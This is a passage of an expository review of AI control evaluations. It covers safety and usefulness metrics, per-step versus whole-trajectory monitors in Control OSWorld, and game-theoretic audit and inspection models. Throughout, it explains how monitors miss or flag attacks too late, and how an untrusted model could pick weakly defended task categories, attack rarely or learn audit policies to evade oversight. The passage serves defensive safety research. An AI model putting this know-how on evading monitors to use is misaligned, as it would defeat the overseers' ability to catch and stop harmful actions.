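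The ratio is a sensible measure when a developer would respond decisively to one clear detection, but the calculation depends on assuming that every attempt has the same odds regardless of earlier attempts, that the attacker neither loses nor learns anything from an unnoticed failure, and that it doesn't choose when to attack. The last assumption probably overstates the protocol's safety the most. Olmo and colleagues found that safety differed widely between categories of side task, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A model that could tell which categories the protocol handled badly would succeed more often than the average suggests.

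The ratio also rises when a protocol catches failed attacks. Suppose the monitor in the example had flagged none of the 60 failed attempts. The ratio would be 30/40, or 75%, the same as the catch rate among completed attacks. If it had flagged all 60, the ratio would be 90/100, or 90%, even though the monitor would have caught the same 30 completed attacks. Catching failed attempts does help against a persistent attacker, because a failed attempt may expose it before it succeeds. But if the deployed model would fail less often than the red team's did, the ratio overstates the protection.

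### Why two safety figures may not be comparable

The order of the four numbers in the example follows mostly from how they are calculated. On any set of runs, the safety ratio is at least as high as either catch rate, and the share of runs without an undetected success is at least as high as the safety ratio. A protocol with a reported safety of 86% may therefore be no safer than one with a reported safety of 60% if the two figures were calculated differently.

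Different measures can also rank protocols differently. Suppose a second monitor faces the same 100 attacks and flags 34 of the 40 that succeed but only six of the 60 that fail. Its catch rate is 40%, below the first monitor's 60%, but it does better on the other three measures: it catches 85% of successful attacks, has a safety ratio of 87%, and leaves 94% of runs without an undetected success. Someone worried about a single disastrous attack would prefer the second monitor, while someone who mainly wanted evidence that a model was hostile might prefer the first.

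*Replication of AI Control Paper*, an undated set of notes on an unfinished project, describes an attempt to reproduce Redwood Research's first control paper with ControlArena. The early results looked about right, but the researcher then found that the paper and the library calculated safety differently. Redwood's paper scored a whole sequence of programming problems, and the protocol failed if it submitted backdoored code even once. The version of ControlArena the researcher used reported the share of attack runs in which the model did not complete the side task. It also used a slightly different calculation for random auditing, which came out as 100% safe. The researcher was still checking these findings, and later versions of the library may differ.

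ControlArena's measure, as the notes describe it, depends heavily on when the protocol acts. In the 100-run example, the model completed the side task 40 times and the monitor read the trajectories only afterwards, so the measure would be 60% even with a perfect monitor. If the protocol instead replaced flagged code before anyone used it, the 30 flagged successes would no longer count as completed and the measure would rise to 90%.

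The definition of safety also affects the red team's best strategy. If each run counts separately, as in ControlArena's measure, the attacker does best by attacking every time. If one undetected backdoor in a long sequence is enough to win, it does better to attack rarely, when the monitor is likely to miss the attack. According to the notes, this is the main reason the results differed from what the researcher expected. Recalculating safety afterwards would not fully fix the comparison, because the attacks themselves were different.

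Budgets also differ between papers. Pramod and colleagues allow a false-positive rate of up to 10%, Olmo and colleagues emphasise 5%, and Chally and Jenish set their main test at 2%. The simplest way to let readers compare results themselves is to report the budget and all four counts from the first table above, since the other measures can be calculated from those.

### Usefulness

Usefulness comes from the honest runs. Let U be the share of main tasks that the untrusted model completes, T the share that the trusted model completes, and b the audit budget. If the trusted model redoes whatever the monitor flags, the untrusted model's work survives in a share 1 − b of honest runs and the trusted model's work replaces it in the rest. Chally and Jenish therefore calculate usefulness as:

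(1 − b)U + bT

With U = 0.8, T = 0.5 and b = 0.05, this gives 0.76 + 0.025 = 0.785, so the protocol lowers the success rate from 80% to 78.5%. The loss is b(U − T), so it grows with the budget and with the gap between the two models' success rates.

This loss is small at the budgets researchers usually consider. With b = 0.05, it cannot exceed five percentage points, even if the trusted model fails every task. Monitoring protocols with the same budget therefore differ mostly in safety, and many papers concentrate on that.

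The formula fits protocols like AISI's "defer to trusted" rule. If a protocol threw flagged work away instead, the second term would disappear and usefulness in the example would be 0.76. If reviewers read the flagged work and released it when they found nothing wrong, usefulness would stay at 0.8. The formula doesn't include the reviewers' time or the cost of running the monitor.

It also assumes that flagged tasks are as easy as the others, which may be too optimistic. If an honest model is more likely to do something odd on a difficult task, the monitor will flag difficult tasks more often, and the trusted model will succeed on fewer than half of the flagged tasks. Researchers can check this by running the trusted model on those tasks.

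### The safety–usefulness frontier

A protocol with an adjustable threshold has different safety and usefulness scores at different settings. At a budget of zero, the monitor flags nothing, so usefulness is 0.8 in the example and the catch rate is zero. At a budget of 100%, the trusted model does everything, so usefulness is 0.5 and no attack gets through. Researchers plot the points in between, with usefulness on one axis and safety on the other. The *safety–usefulness frontier* is the outer edge of this graph, which shows the most safety any tested protocol provides at each level of usefulness.

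One protocol *dominates* another if it is at least as good on both safety and usefulness and better on at least one. For example, a protocol dominates another that is equally useful but less safe.

Random auditing is again a good baseline. If the trusted model redoes a random 5% of the work, usefulness is 0.785 and the catch rate is 5%. A monitor that catches 60% of attacks with the same amount of work redone is equally useful and safer. With random auditing, the trusted model would have to redo 60% of the work to catch as many attacks, and usefulness would fall to 0.62.

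The method works only if U is larger than T. Otherwise the formula gives a higher usefulness as the budget grows, so there appears to be no trade-off between auditing and usefulness. Chally and Jenish drew no frontier because a faulty usefulness score put their trusted model ahead of the untrusted one.

Often neither of two protocols dominates the other. Suppose protocol A catches 30% of attacks at a 1% budget and 60% at 5%, while protocol B catches 40% at 1% and 50% at 5%. Both use the same two models, so both have a usefulness of 0.797 at the 1% budget and 0.785 at the 5% budget. B is on the frontier at 1% and A is on it at 5%. An organisation whose reviewers can read only 1% of honest runs should choose B, even if A has the higher AUROC.

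## How does measurement change when an agent acts in many steps?

The calculations above give each run a single suspicion score. That suits a programming problem from APPS, where the untrusted model submits one program and the monitor can read all of it before anyone uses it. An agent may take dozens of actions, each of which changes real files or accounts, so it can do damage long before it finishes. To prevent this, a monitor has to check each action before it runs. The monitor then has less evidence than it would have at the end of the run, and each check is another chance of a false alarm.

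### Harm partway through a run

Whether an action is safe often depends on what came before it. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles personal data in its first two steps because it needs the data for an authorised report. A monitor that stopped the agent there would block legitimate work, but the same data could do harm if they later went to the wrong recipient.

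Labelling a whole trajectory "harmful" doesn't show when a monitor should have stepped in. Gu and colleagues therefore mark three points in each harmful trajectory: the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm. All three can fall on the same step, or the warning signs can appear long before the harm. A monitor should intervene once the risk is visible and while the harm can still be prevented.

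Ctrl-Z extended control evaluation to agents that act in many steps, and compared protocols by the trade-off between safety and usefulness, according to *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025). ControlArena's bash setting derives from Ctrl-Z, according to PyPI, so researchers can use the library to test monitors that follow a series of commands as well as monitors that read a single program.

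### Control OSWorld

Control OSWorld, a later setting built on ControlArena, records exactly when the harm happens. Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov released it in October 2026. The agent works on a desktop computer, and its main tasks are 318 of the 369 in OSWorld, a public benchmark of computer work such as editing spreadsheets and managing email. The setting leaves out tasks that needed Google Drive, tasks labeled infeasible in the benchmark, and tasks that an agent could not complete through the screen alone.

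The researchers then produced 81 side tasks. One model drafted them, another scored the drafts, and a person reviewed the doubtful cases. Each main task has one side task, which it may share with other main tasks. In one pair, the main task is to reorder the columns of a sales spreadsheet, and the side task is to inflate one of the sales figures. Programs check whether each task is complete, so the results do not depend on a model's judgement of the outcome. In 27 pairs, completing the side task makes the main task count as a failure, and the researchers leave these pairs out when they report success at the main task.

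A run begins with the user's request and a screenshot. At each step the agent reasons privately, may write text that the user can see, and chooses an action. The virtual machine carries out the action and returns a new screenshot. The run ends when the agent submits its work or reaches 75 steps.

After every action, a program checks whether the side task is complete. The step at which the agent completes it is called t*. A single check at the end of the run would show that the harm had happened but not whether a monitor had flagged the run in time.

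The study compares two monitors that score runs from 0 to 100. The whole-trajectory monitor reads the finished run and scores it once. The per-step monitor gives a score at every step, after the agent has chosen its action but before the action runs. It sees the earlier steps and rates the whole run so far, including the latest action. It cannot see that action's effect because the screenshot that would show it does not exist yet.

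### A flag counts only if it comes in time

The per-step monitor produces many scores for each run, so the researchers need a rule that turns them into one result. They use the highest score. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the scores at each step, T the number of steps in the run, and τ the threshold. The monitor catches an attack if:

max(s₁, …, s_t*) ≥ τ

It raises a false alarm on an honest run if:

max(s₁, …, s_T) ≥ τ

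For an attack, only the scores up to and including t* matter. A flag at t* counts because the monitor scores the action before it runs and could still stop it, but a flag one step later is a miss. Every step matters in an honest run, since a flag at any point would interrupt legitimate work.

Suppose an attacking agent completes its side task at step 6, and the monitor scores its first seven steps 5, 10, 15, 20, 40, 70 and 95 for suspicion. With a threshold of 60, the monitor flags step 6 and catches the attack. With a threshold of 80, it flags only step 7, after the side task is complete, so the attack counts as a miss despite that step's very high score. An honest run with scores of 65, 20, 10, 5 and 5 averages 21, but at a threshold of 60 it counts as a false alarm because of its first step.

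The rule can apply only to attacks that succeed, because a run in which the agent never completes the side task has no t*.

It also gives credit for a flag at step 1, when the agent may have done nothing towards the side task. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) argues that such flags are false alarms that happen to fall in harmful trajectories. The paper tested a guardrail that used 847 text-matching rules to look for dangerous code. It flagged 86% of the harmful trajectories, but more than three quarters of its alerts came while the agent was still doing legitimate work. The paper's own measure is the share of detected harmful trajectories in which the first flag comes at the first harmful step or up to three steps later. The guardrail scored 0.23, and random timing scored 0.24.

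*DreamGuard* (2026) uses a measure that rewards early flags, and counts an intervention only if it comes before the first hazardous step. The choice of rule can reverse a result. If an agent does all its harm at step 10, a flag at step 7 counts in Control OSWorld and *DreamGuard* but not in *StepShield*. A flag at step 10 counts in Control OSWorld and *StepShield* but not in *DreamGuard*, and a flag at step 12 counts only in *StepShield*.

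Control OSWorld's rule seems reasonable for a monitor with a low false-positive rate. A monitor that could not detect attacks would flag attack runs no more often than honest runs, so at a false-positive rate of 3%, chance would add at most about three percentage points to the catch rate. Some early flags are also justified, because the agent may already be preparing the side task. The objection by Felicia and colleagues matters much more for a guardrail that constantly raises false alarms.

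### Whole trajectories against single steps

In the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the untrusted agent and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the monitor. Haiku saw all the available inputs (the agent's actions, visible text and screenshots) but not the agent's private reasoning or instructions. Sonnet completed the side task in 275 of the 318 attack runs. In 104 of those 275, it failed the main task, partly because of the incompatible pairs. These 104 runs still count as successful attacks, although in real use the unfinished work might prompt someone to investigate.

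The table gives the catch rate among completed attacks, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| False-positive rate | Whole trajectory, scored after the run | Each step, scored before it runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 85% (62–98%) | 49% (19–72%) |
| 3% | 97% (93–99%) | 71% (57–91%) |
| 5% | 97% (95–99%) | 88% (70–98%) |

At a 3% false-positive rate, the per-step monitor's catch rate was 26 percentage points lower, and the intervals do not overlap. The measured gap at 1% is even larger but less certain. The intervals there overlap in the full results, although Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov write that they do not. One per cent of 318 honest runs is about three runs, so the threshold depends on the few honest runs that happened to score highest. A real drop is still likely, because the partial AUROC up to 3% fell from 0.935 to 0.766 and its intervals do not quite overlap. The ordinary AUROC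 again showed little of the difference (0.992 against 0.980).

The two columns also measure different things. The whole-trajectory monitor catches 97% of attacks, but only after they are complete, so it prevents none of them. The per-step monitor catches 71%, all early enough for a protocol to stop the side task. The 71% figure is therefore the relevant one for irreversible harm. A protocol could use both monitors, but the researchers tested them separately, and false alarms from both would count against the same audit budget.

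### Why the per-step monitor missed more

The per-step monitor caught fewer attacks than the whole-trajectory monitor because of its scores on honest runs, rather than lower scores on attacks. For completed attacks, its highest score up to t* averaged 92, while the whole-trajectory monitor's score averaged 64.

Steps in honest runs scored only 8 on average. The highest score in each honest run averaged 16, with a standard deviation of 23, so a few honest runs must have contained a step that looked very suspicious. To keep false alarms to 1% of runs, the threshold has to be above nearly all of those steps. This made the threshold so high that only about half of the attacks reached it, even though attacks scored 92 on average.

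Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov attribute most of the gap to the opening steps. Early in a run, the per-step monitor has little context, so it often gives an honest action a high score. The whole-trajectory monitor scores only once, at the end, when it may be obvious that the action was a normal part of the work. The per-step monitor may give lower scores later, but taking the maximum still counts the early mistake.

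Monitors that read a model's reasoning have a similar problem. In an experiment in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), monitors did worse when they judged a reasoning trace one step at a time than when they read it whole. Most of the extra false alarms came from the weaker monitors. The worst passed only 18% of the traces it should have passed, while the best passed 97%. Since control protocols usually rely on a weaker model as the monitor, this result is discouraging for per-step checks.

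The experiment does not show which part of the change made monitoring worse. Step-by-step judging split the trace into pieces, hid the rest of the trace and required a decision on each piece. Control OSWorld's comparison also combines several changes: the per-step monitor has less context, scores many times and has to flag the attack by t*. Researchers could at least isolate the effect of the deadline by rescoring the same runs and counting flags after t* as catches. If the catch rate rose to nearly 97%, the monitor would be recognising attacks but flagging them too late.

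### How false alarms add up

Even a monitor that rarely flags an honest step can flag a large share of honest runs. If each of 40 steps had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the monitor would flag about 33% of honest runs (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), far more than reviewers with an audit budget of 1–5% could read.

The problem grows with the length of the task. A task in the original OSWorld takes an agent about 30 steps. In XLANG Lab and collaborators' *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor with 108 longer tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task. The table applies the same calculation to runs of different lengths and gives the error rate per step that would limit false alarms to 3% of runs.

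| Steps in the run | Honest runs flagged, at 1% per step | Rate per step needed for 3% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 0.10% |
| 40 | 33% | 0.076% |
| 75 | 53% | 0.041% |
| 318 | 96% | 0.0096% |

For the longest runs, the monitor could afford only about one false flag in 10,000 steps.

These figures assume that the steps are independent, but *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) points out that the scores within a run generally are not. A monitor that flags one step of an honest run will probably flag others in the same run, so the false flags cluster in fewer runs. If the monitor flagged either every step of a run or none, a 1% rate per step would mean a 1% rate per run. If no 40-step run had more than one false flag, the rate per run would be 40%. The rate per step is therefore not enough to predict how many honest runs a monitor will interrupt.

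The solution is to calibrate on whole runs. An honest run contains a false alarm if its highest score reaches the threshold. Researchers can therefore take the highest score from each honest run, sort these scores, and set the threshold as they would with one score per run. Control OSWorld and *DreamGuard* both use this method, which requires no assumption about how the steps are related.

Sadhuka and colleagues add a guarantee about the true false-alarm rate. With enough honest runs, researchers can choose a threshold that gives them, for example, 95% confidence that this rate is no higher than their limit. At that confidence level, the smallest sufficient sample is ln(0.05)/ln(1 − limit), rounded up, or 99 runs for a 3% limit and 299 runs for a 1% limit. Control OSWorld's 318 honest runs would just be enough for the 1% limit, but the threshold would have to be the highest score in the sample,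 and the monitor could flag only runs that exceeded it. That threshold is stricter than the one used for the 49% figure, so a developer who wanted the guarantee would catch even fewer attacks.

Such a guarantee holds only if later runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and a change in length is enough to break it. For example, if the steps were independent, a threshold that flags 3% of honest 30-step runs would flag about 28% of honest 318-step runs.

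### Where in the run a score comes

A single threshold treats a score of 60 at step 2 the same as a score of 60 at step 50. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) name this as a limitation of their method, because scores may change systematically during a run. They suggest calibrating a separate threshold for each step. This might help in Control OSWorld, where honest runs often get their highest scores early. A higher threshold for the opening steps would remove many false alarms and let researchers use a lower one later. But the monitor would then miss more attacks that finish early, and researchers would need enough honest runs to set all the thresholds.

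Sadhuka and colleagues instead combine all the scores so far into one measure of evidence, which grows as suspicious steps accumulate. Schirmer and colleagues compared this approach with a single threshold on solutions to mathematical problems, where the monitor had to detect that the model was heading for a wrong answer. The accumulated evidence found more of the wrong solutions but took much longer than the single threshold, which raised its alarms about halfway through. A control protocol may not have time to wait for the more accurate result. The models were also not trying to hide their mistakes, so neither method's results carry over directly to an attacking agent.

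Schirmer and colleagues measure speed by *detection delay*, the average share of steps that have passed when the monitor correctly raises an alarm. This is less useful in a control evaluation than a comparison with t*, because an alarm halfway through the run is in time only if the agent has not yet completed its side task.

### What happens after a flag

AI companies already use per-step checks in their products. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that reviews the coding agent's actions before they run. Anthropic tuned it mainly for agents that make mistakes or go beyond what the user wanted, not for hostile ones. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the full system blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions.

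Anthropic notes that this rate "sounds small" but would be a serious problem in long tasks if every false alarm ended the session. With 40 independent actions, about 15% of harmless sessions would end that way. In auto mode, the agent is instead told that the classifier blocked the action, and it looks for another approach. The system involves a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in one session.

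Rates per action and per session can also differ widely in real use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included at least one block. Some of those blocks were presumably correct, so the 10% is not a false-positive rate.

How a protocol responds to a flag affects both results of a control evaluation. Control OSWorld counts an attack as caught if the monitor flags any step up to t*. Stopping the run at the first flag prevents the side task, but if the protocol blocks only the flagged action, the agent can continue and may still complete the side task later. The same catch rate would then overstate safety.

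The effect of a false alarm also changes. If a protocol stops the run, the rest of the honest work is lost unless a person or the trusted model takes over, but if it blocks only one action, almost nothing may be lost. The usefulness formula (1 − b)U + bT does not fit protocols that block single actions, because nobody redoes the whole task. Researchers would have to run the honest tasks with the protocol in place and count how many the agent still completes. Sanchez del Rio and Terekhov tested monitors and left full protocols to future work, but they did measure a baseline for such a test. With no protocol interrupting it, Sonnet 4.6 completed 66% of the 318 main tasks in honest mode.

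## What does treating the evaluation as a game add?

A control evaluation tests a protocol against the attacks a red team tried, but a deployed model might choose more damaging ones. *Games for AI Control* models the safety evaluation as a formal game between the people who choose the safeguards and an adversarial model. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) group this paper with studies of guardrails that assume the models are misaligned.

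The mathematics behind this idea is much older than AI control. Tax authorities, arms inspectors and airport police all have to spread a few checks over many places, and the people they are trying to catch may know how they choose where to check.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game in this sense has players, a set of strategies for each player, and a payoff for every combination of strategies. In a control evaluation, the blue team's strategies are protocols and the red team's are attacks. The payoff might be the damage done, or a score that combines safety with usefulness.

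A game is *zero-sum* if one player's gain is always the other's loss. *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022) describes a two-player zero-sum game as a table of numbers. One player chooses a row while the other chooses a column, and the number where they meet is the amount one player gains and the other loses.

Suppose an untrusted model does one server task and one website task each day, and attacks in one of them. A reviewer has time to check only one task. An unchecked attack does 3 units of damage on the server task and 1 on the website task. A checked attack does no damage, because the reviewer recognises and undoes it.

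"Always check the server task" is a *pure strategy*, meaning the reviewer makes the same choice every day. An attacker who knows this will attack the website, so the worst case is 1. If the reviewer always checks the website task, the worst case is 3.

The reviewer can do better with a *mixed strategy*, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. Let p be the probability of checking the server task. An attack on the server then costs 3(1 − p) on average, and an attack on the website costs p. As p rises, server attacks become less damaging and website attacks become more damaging, so the worst case is lowest where the two are equal. That happens at p = 0.75:

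| Protocol | Attack on the server | Attack on the website | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always check the server task | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always check the website task | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Check the server task with probability 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The attacker can randomise too. If it attacks the server with probability 0.25 and the website with probability 0.75, it does 0.75 damage on average whichever task the reviewer checks. It attacks the server less often, even though an unchecked attack there does three times the damage, because the reviewer usually checks the server.

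The reviewer can therefore keep the average damage down to 0.75, and the attacker can be sure of doing at least 0.75. This number is the *minimax value* of the game. In 1928 John von Neumann proved that every game of this type has one. If x is the reviewer's mixed strategy, y is the attacker's, and L(x, y) is the average damage, then:

minₓ maxᵧ L(x, y) = maxᵧ minₓ L(x, y)

The left side is the damage when the reviewer prepares for the worst attack, and the right side is the damage when the attacker prepares for the best check.

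The example is a small version of the model in *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013), where a hospital decides which employee accesses to patient records to audit. That model has any number of targets but only one audit. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends it to several audits.

### What a test can miss

Suppose researchers test these protocols with a red team that attacks only server tasks. "Always check the server task" gets a perfect score of 0, although its worst case is 1. The randomised protocol scores 0.75, so the researchers would probably reject it even though it has the best worst case.

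Adding website attacks to the test may not solve the problem. If half the attacks target each task, "always check the server task" has an average loss of 0.5, and the randomised protocol still has a loss of 0.75. The predictable protocol does better on average because the red team spends half its attacks on a task that the reviewer always checks, which a capable attacker would avoid. To estimate the worst case, researchers have to find the most damaging attack against each protocol separately.

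An experiment measures the damage from the attacks the red team tried. Apart from sampling error, this is a lower bound on the worst-case damage, and a stronger red team brings it closer to the worst case. A game gives the damage from the best reply, but only among the replies its designers included. In the example, 0.75 is exactly right for the table but may be badly wrong for the workplace the table represents.

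The two methods can be combined, because experiments can supply the numbers in the table. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes inspection games that allow for false alarms and missed violations. Suppose an experiment shows that the reviewer recognises only 80% of the attacks they read. The expected damage is now 3(1 − 0.8p) from an attack on the server and 1 − 0.8(1 − p) from an attack on the website. Both equal 0.9 at p = 0.875. The measured catch rate has changed the best protocol as well as the expected damage.

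### Who commits first

With pure strategies, the damage depends on who moves first. If the reviewer has to announce which task they will check, they can limit the damage to 1 at best. If the attacker has to announce its target, the reviewer checks that task and the damage is 0.

By the minimax theorem, the order stops mattering once both players can randomise. The reviewer could publish the probability of 0.75 and be no worse off, but they have to hide the result of each day's draw. An attacker who saw it would always attack the unchecked task and do an average of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5 in damage, more than if the reviewer always checked the server.

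In a *Stackelberg game*, one player commits to a strategy and the other sees it before responding. A control evaluation has roughly this form, since the blue team builds a protocol and the red team then looks for ways past it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two systems that use such games. One plans checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and the other assigns armed marshals to American flights.

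Blocki and colleagues prefer this form partly because a good audit method should still work when everyone knows it, as a good encryption method does. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026) make a similar argument about AI oversight in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*. They concede that an attacker will rarely know an audit policy completely, but argue that a policy that works against an attacker who has learned part of it will probably work against one who knows less. They mainly have in mind human attackers, such as annotators who corrupt training data.

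This assumption seems sensible for control evaluations too. A deployed model might learn how its developer monitors it, and a protocol that depends on the model not having this information would then fail without warning.

### Attacks over many tasks

The daily example treats each day separately, but an organisation may have a fixed number of audits to spread over a long period. Mathematicians have studied this problem since the 1960s as the *inspection game*, originally for arms control. An inspector has m inspections to use over n periods, and an inspectee decides when to break the rules. The inspector wants to save inspections for periods when the inspectee breaks the rules, and the inspectee wants to break them only when no inspection is coming. Each could exploit a predictable plan by the other, so both randomise.

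*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) solves a version in which the game ends as soon as an inspection finds a violation. This is the same as a rule that shuts a model down after one confirmed attack. If the inspectee faces no further penalty, the best schedule makes every set of m periods equally likely to be inspected.

With n tasks and m audits, a model that attacks in every task until an audit catches it succeeds (n − m)/(m + 1) times on average. With 100 tasks and five audits, it succeeds about 16 times (95/6), even if reviewers recognise every attack they read.

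The inspector's best schedule also doesn't depend on how many violations have already succeeded, which is useful because an inspector normally doesn't know that number. This result requires the penalty for a caught violation to be proportional to what the violator would have gained, so it doesn't apply to every deployment.

### What the game assumes

The calculations so far take the payoffs as known, but there is no agreed way to measure how much worse a stolen password is than a hidden flaw in a program. Kim and colleagues say that estimating payoffs is a main difficulty, especially because the estimates should reflect rare disasters more than average errors. If an estimate is wrong, the calculated strategy can do worse than a crude one. Suppose an unchecked server attack actually causes a loss of 9. A reviewer who still uses p = 0.75 has a worst-case expected loss of 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, while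 one who always checks the server has a worst-case loss of 1. Always checking the server is better whenever the true loss from an unchecked server attack exceeds 4.

The designers also have to list the strategies. Suppose they forgot that the model also does database tasks, where an unchecked attack causes a loss of 2. The reviewer never checks these tasks, so the true worst case is a loss of 2, although the game's value is 0.75. With database tasks in the table and only one check a day, the best protocol checks the server 60% of the time, the database 40% and the website never. Its worst case is 1.2. A missing row or column can therefore change the whole protocol, including how often it checks the tasks that were already listed.

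This is probably the most serious weakness for agents. A reviewer's choices are easy to list, but an agent that can run any command has a practically unlimited number of attacks, some of which combine several harmless-looking steps. Kim and colleagues also find it unclear how to represent multi-part tasks as separate targets. A red team has an advantage here because it can invent attacks that nobody has listed.

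The minimax strategy also assumes an opponent that always finds the best reply and wants only to do damage. This assumption is safer than the others. If the payoffs and strategies are right, the damage cannot average more than 0.75, whether or not the attacker plays well. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game model of when AI companies should release new systems, uses the same reasoning. It treats its zero-sum result as an upper bound on harm because attacking has drawbacks for a real adversary, who would therefore attack less.

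The drawback of the minimax strategy is excessive caution. If the untrusted model could attack only website tasks, the reviewer could check those every day and lose nothing, but the minimax strategy would still lose 0.75.

A reviewer may also be able to deter an attacker that has something to lose. Blocki and colleagues include a punishment for a caught attacker, and the option of not attacking at all. Suppose the untrusted model gains as much as the organisation loses from an unchecked attack, but loses 2 when the reviewer catches it, perhaps because the developer shuts it down. If the reviewer checks the server with probability 0.65, then the model can expect:

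- 0.35 × 3 − 0.65 × 2 = −0.25 from an attack on the server;
- 0.65 × 1 − 0.35 × 2 = −0.05 from an attack on the website.

Neither attack is worthwhile, so a model that followed these incentives would not attack and the damage would be 0. With the minimax probability of 0.75, it would attack the website and do 0.75 in damage on average. The best protocol against a damage-maximising attacker is therefore not the best against one that tries to avoid being caught.

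Deterrence fails if the reviewer has misjudged what the model wants. A model that doesn't mind being shut down would attack the server and do an average of 0.35 × 3 = 1.05 in damage. Choosing the deterrent protocol reduces average damage by 0.75 if the reviewer's guess is right and increases it by 0.3 if the guess is wrong. Control researchers have good reason not to rely on this guess, because a model's inclinations are hard to measure.

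Security planners often have to guess at attackers' motives. Korzhyk and colleagues note that the security games used in practice are not zero-sum, because attackers may care about things that hardly affect the defender, such as publicity. They call the usual assumption that both sides know each other's payoffs "at best an approximation of the truth". In one of their examples, a defender can protect one of three targets that attract the attacker equally. Protecting each target a third of the time minimises the attacker's gain, but the defender gets its own best guaranteed result by protecting them 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 of the time.

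When the attacker is indifferent between options, its choice can still matter to the defender. If the reviewer in the deterrence example checked the server with probability 0.6, a server attack would gain the model 0, the same as doing nothing. Korzhyk and colleagues assume that the attacker breaks such ties in the defender's favour, since the defender can usually ensure this by adjusting its probabilities slightly. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026), which studies fraudulent benefit claims, makes the opposite assumption. When several patterns of behaviour are stable, it judges an audit policy by the one that is worst for the auditor. This worst-case assumption is closer to the approach of a control evaluation.

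Deterrence also depends on the organisation continuing to audit even when it finds nothing. Von Stengel shows that an inspector who can publicly commit to a random schedule may get the inspectee to obey the rules as long as any inspections remain. Without that commitment, the inspector would be tempted to stop inspecting.

Agarwal and colleagues study a game without such a commitment, in which a *solver* answers questions and an *auditor* decides whether to check the answers. At equilibrium, where neither would gain by changing its behaviour alone, the auditor checks with probability G/R. G is the solver's extra gain from misbehaving, and R is the gap between its reward for a good answer and its reward for a bad one that the auditor catches. Doubling R halves the rate of auditing but doesn't change the rate of misbehaviour, which depends only on the auditor's rewards. A harsher penalty can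 therefore reduce oversight without making the solver behave better, at least in this simple game.

### Games in which the agent may cooperate

Overman and Bayati do not assume that the agent is hostile. In their game, the agent chooses at each step whether to act alone or ask for help, while a human chooses whether to trust it or oversee it. The human can replace the agent's action only if the agent asks and the human has chosen to oversee. The game extends the *off-switch game*, in which an agent has a reason to let people shut it down if it is uncertain about its own goals and treats their decision as useful information.

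Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, if the agent benefits from acting alone instead of asking the human, that choice cannot leave the human worse off. The main condition is that a single function captures the incentives of both the agent and the human, so any change in behaviour that raises the agent's result raises this function by the same amount. The human must also get no separate benefit from being asked. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, which penalises unsafe actions and slightly penalises asking and overseeing.

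The experiment tested this with two language models of about 30 billion parameters, one acting as the agent and the other as the human. The tasks were simulated jobs with underspecified instructions, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. After training, the agent asked for help at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. The model playing the human chose to oversee 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. The two had learned to use oversight where it was needed, although neither could see the other's choice in advance.

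These results have little bearing on an agent that wants to do harm, because it could always choose to act alone and the rules of the game would prevent the human from stopping it. Overman and Bayati exclude human overrides because they want to study what makes an agent defer voluntarily, and they present their work as a complement to AI control.

Even a weaker version of their guarantee depends heavily on shared interests. If the agent's and the human's values for any outcome never differ by more than δ, then whenever the agent gains more than 2δ by acting alone, the human gains too. With δ = 1, an agent that gains 3 by acting alone is certain to benefit the human. For a hostile agent, δ might be so large that no action would gain it more than 2δ.

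## What can make the numbers wrong?

Every calculation so far, including the payoffs in a game, starts from measured rates, and faulty measurement can distort those rates without causing any visible error. Chally and Jenish's evaluation of cyber agents is most useful as a study of such measurement faults. Their usefulness score was faulty, so they could not produce a safety–usefulness frontier, and their first monitor could not operate at their planned audit budget.

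### The evaluation on CyberGym

The 25 tasks came from CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 real software vulnerabilities. Chally and Jenish chose them mostly from smaller codebases and ran each one 12 times, with at most eight steps per run.

They pre-registered the study, fixing their hypotheses and measures before they saw the results. Their main prediction was that monitoring would catch at least 15 percentage points more attacks than random auditing at a 2% audit budget. They later had to change some of the measures, but readers can see which results follow the original plan and which came from a second attempt.

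In a second pre-registered experiment, eight open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including the original monitor, rescored the untrusted model's 225 runs.

### When tied scores put a budget out of reach

With 75 honest runs, a 2% limit on false alarms allows only one, because two would be 2.7%. The researchers therefore needed a threshold that only one honest run reached.

The monitor could give any score from 0 to 1, but it used only seven: 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. It gave its highest score, 0.9, to 11 of the 75 honest runs and 19 of the 150 attack runs. A threshold of 0.9 flags all of these, for a false-positive rate of 14.7% and a catch rate of 12.7%. Any higher threshold flags nothing, so the catch rate was zero at false-positive budgets of 2%, 3.3%, 5% and 10%.

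Pramod and colleagues use the term *saturation floor* for the lowest false-positive rate such a monitor can reach. They found much higher floors when they tested monitors on agents that had read malicious instructions planted by an outsider. One monitor gave its top score to so many harmless runs that its floor was 63%, and another had a floor of 86%.

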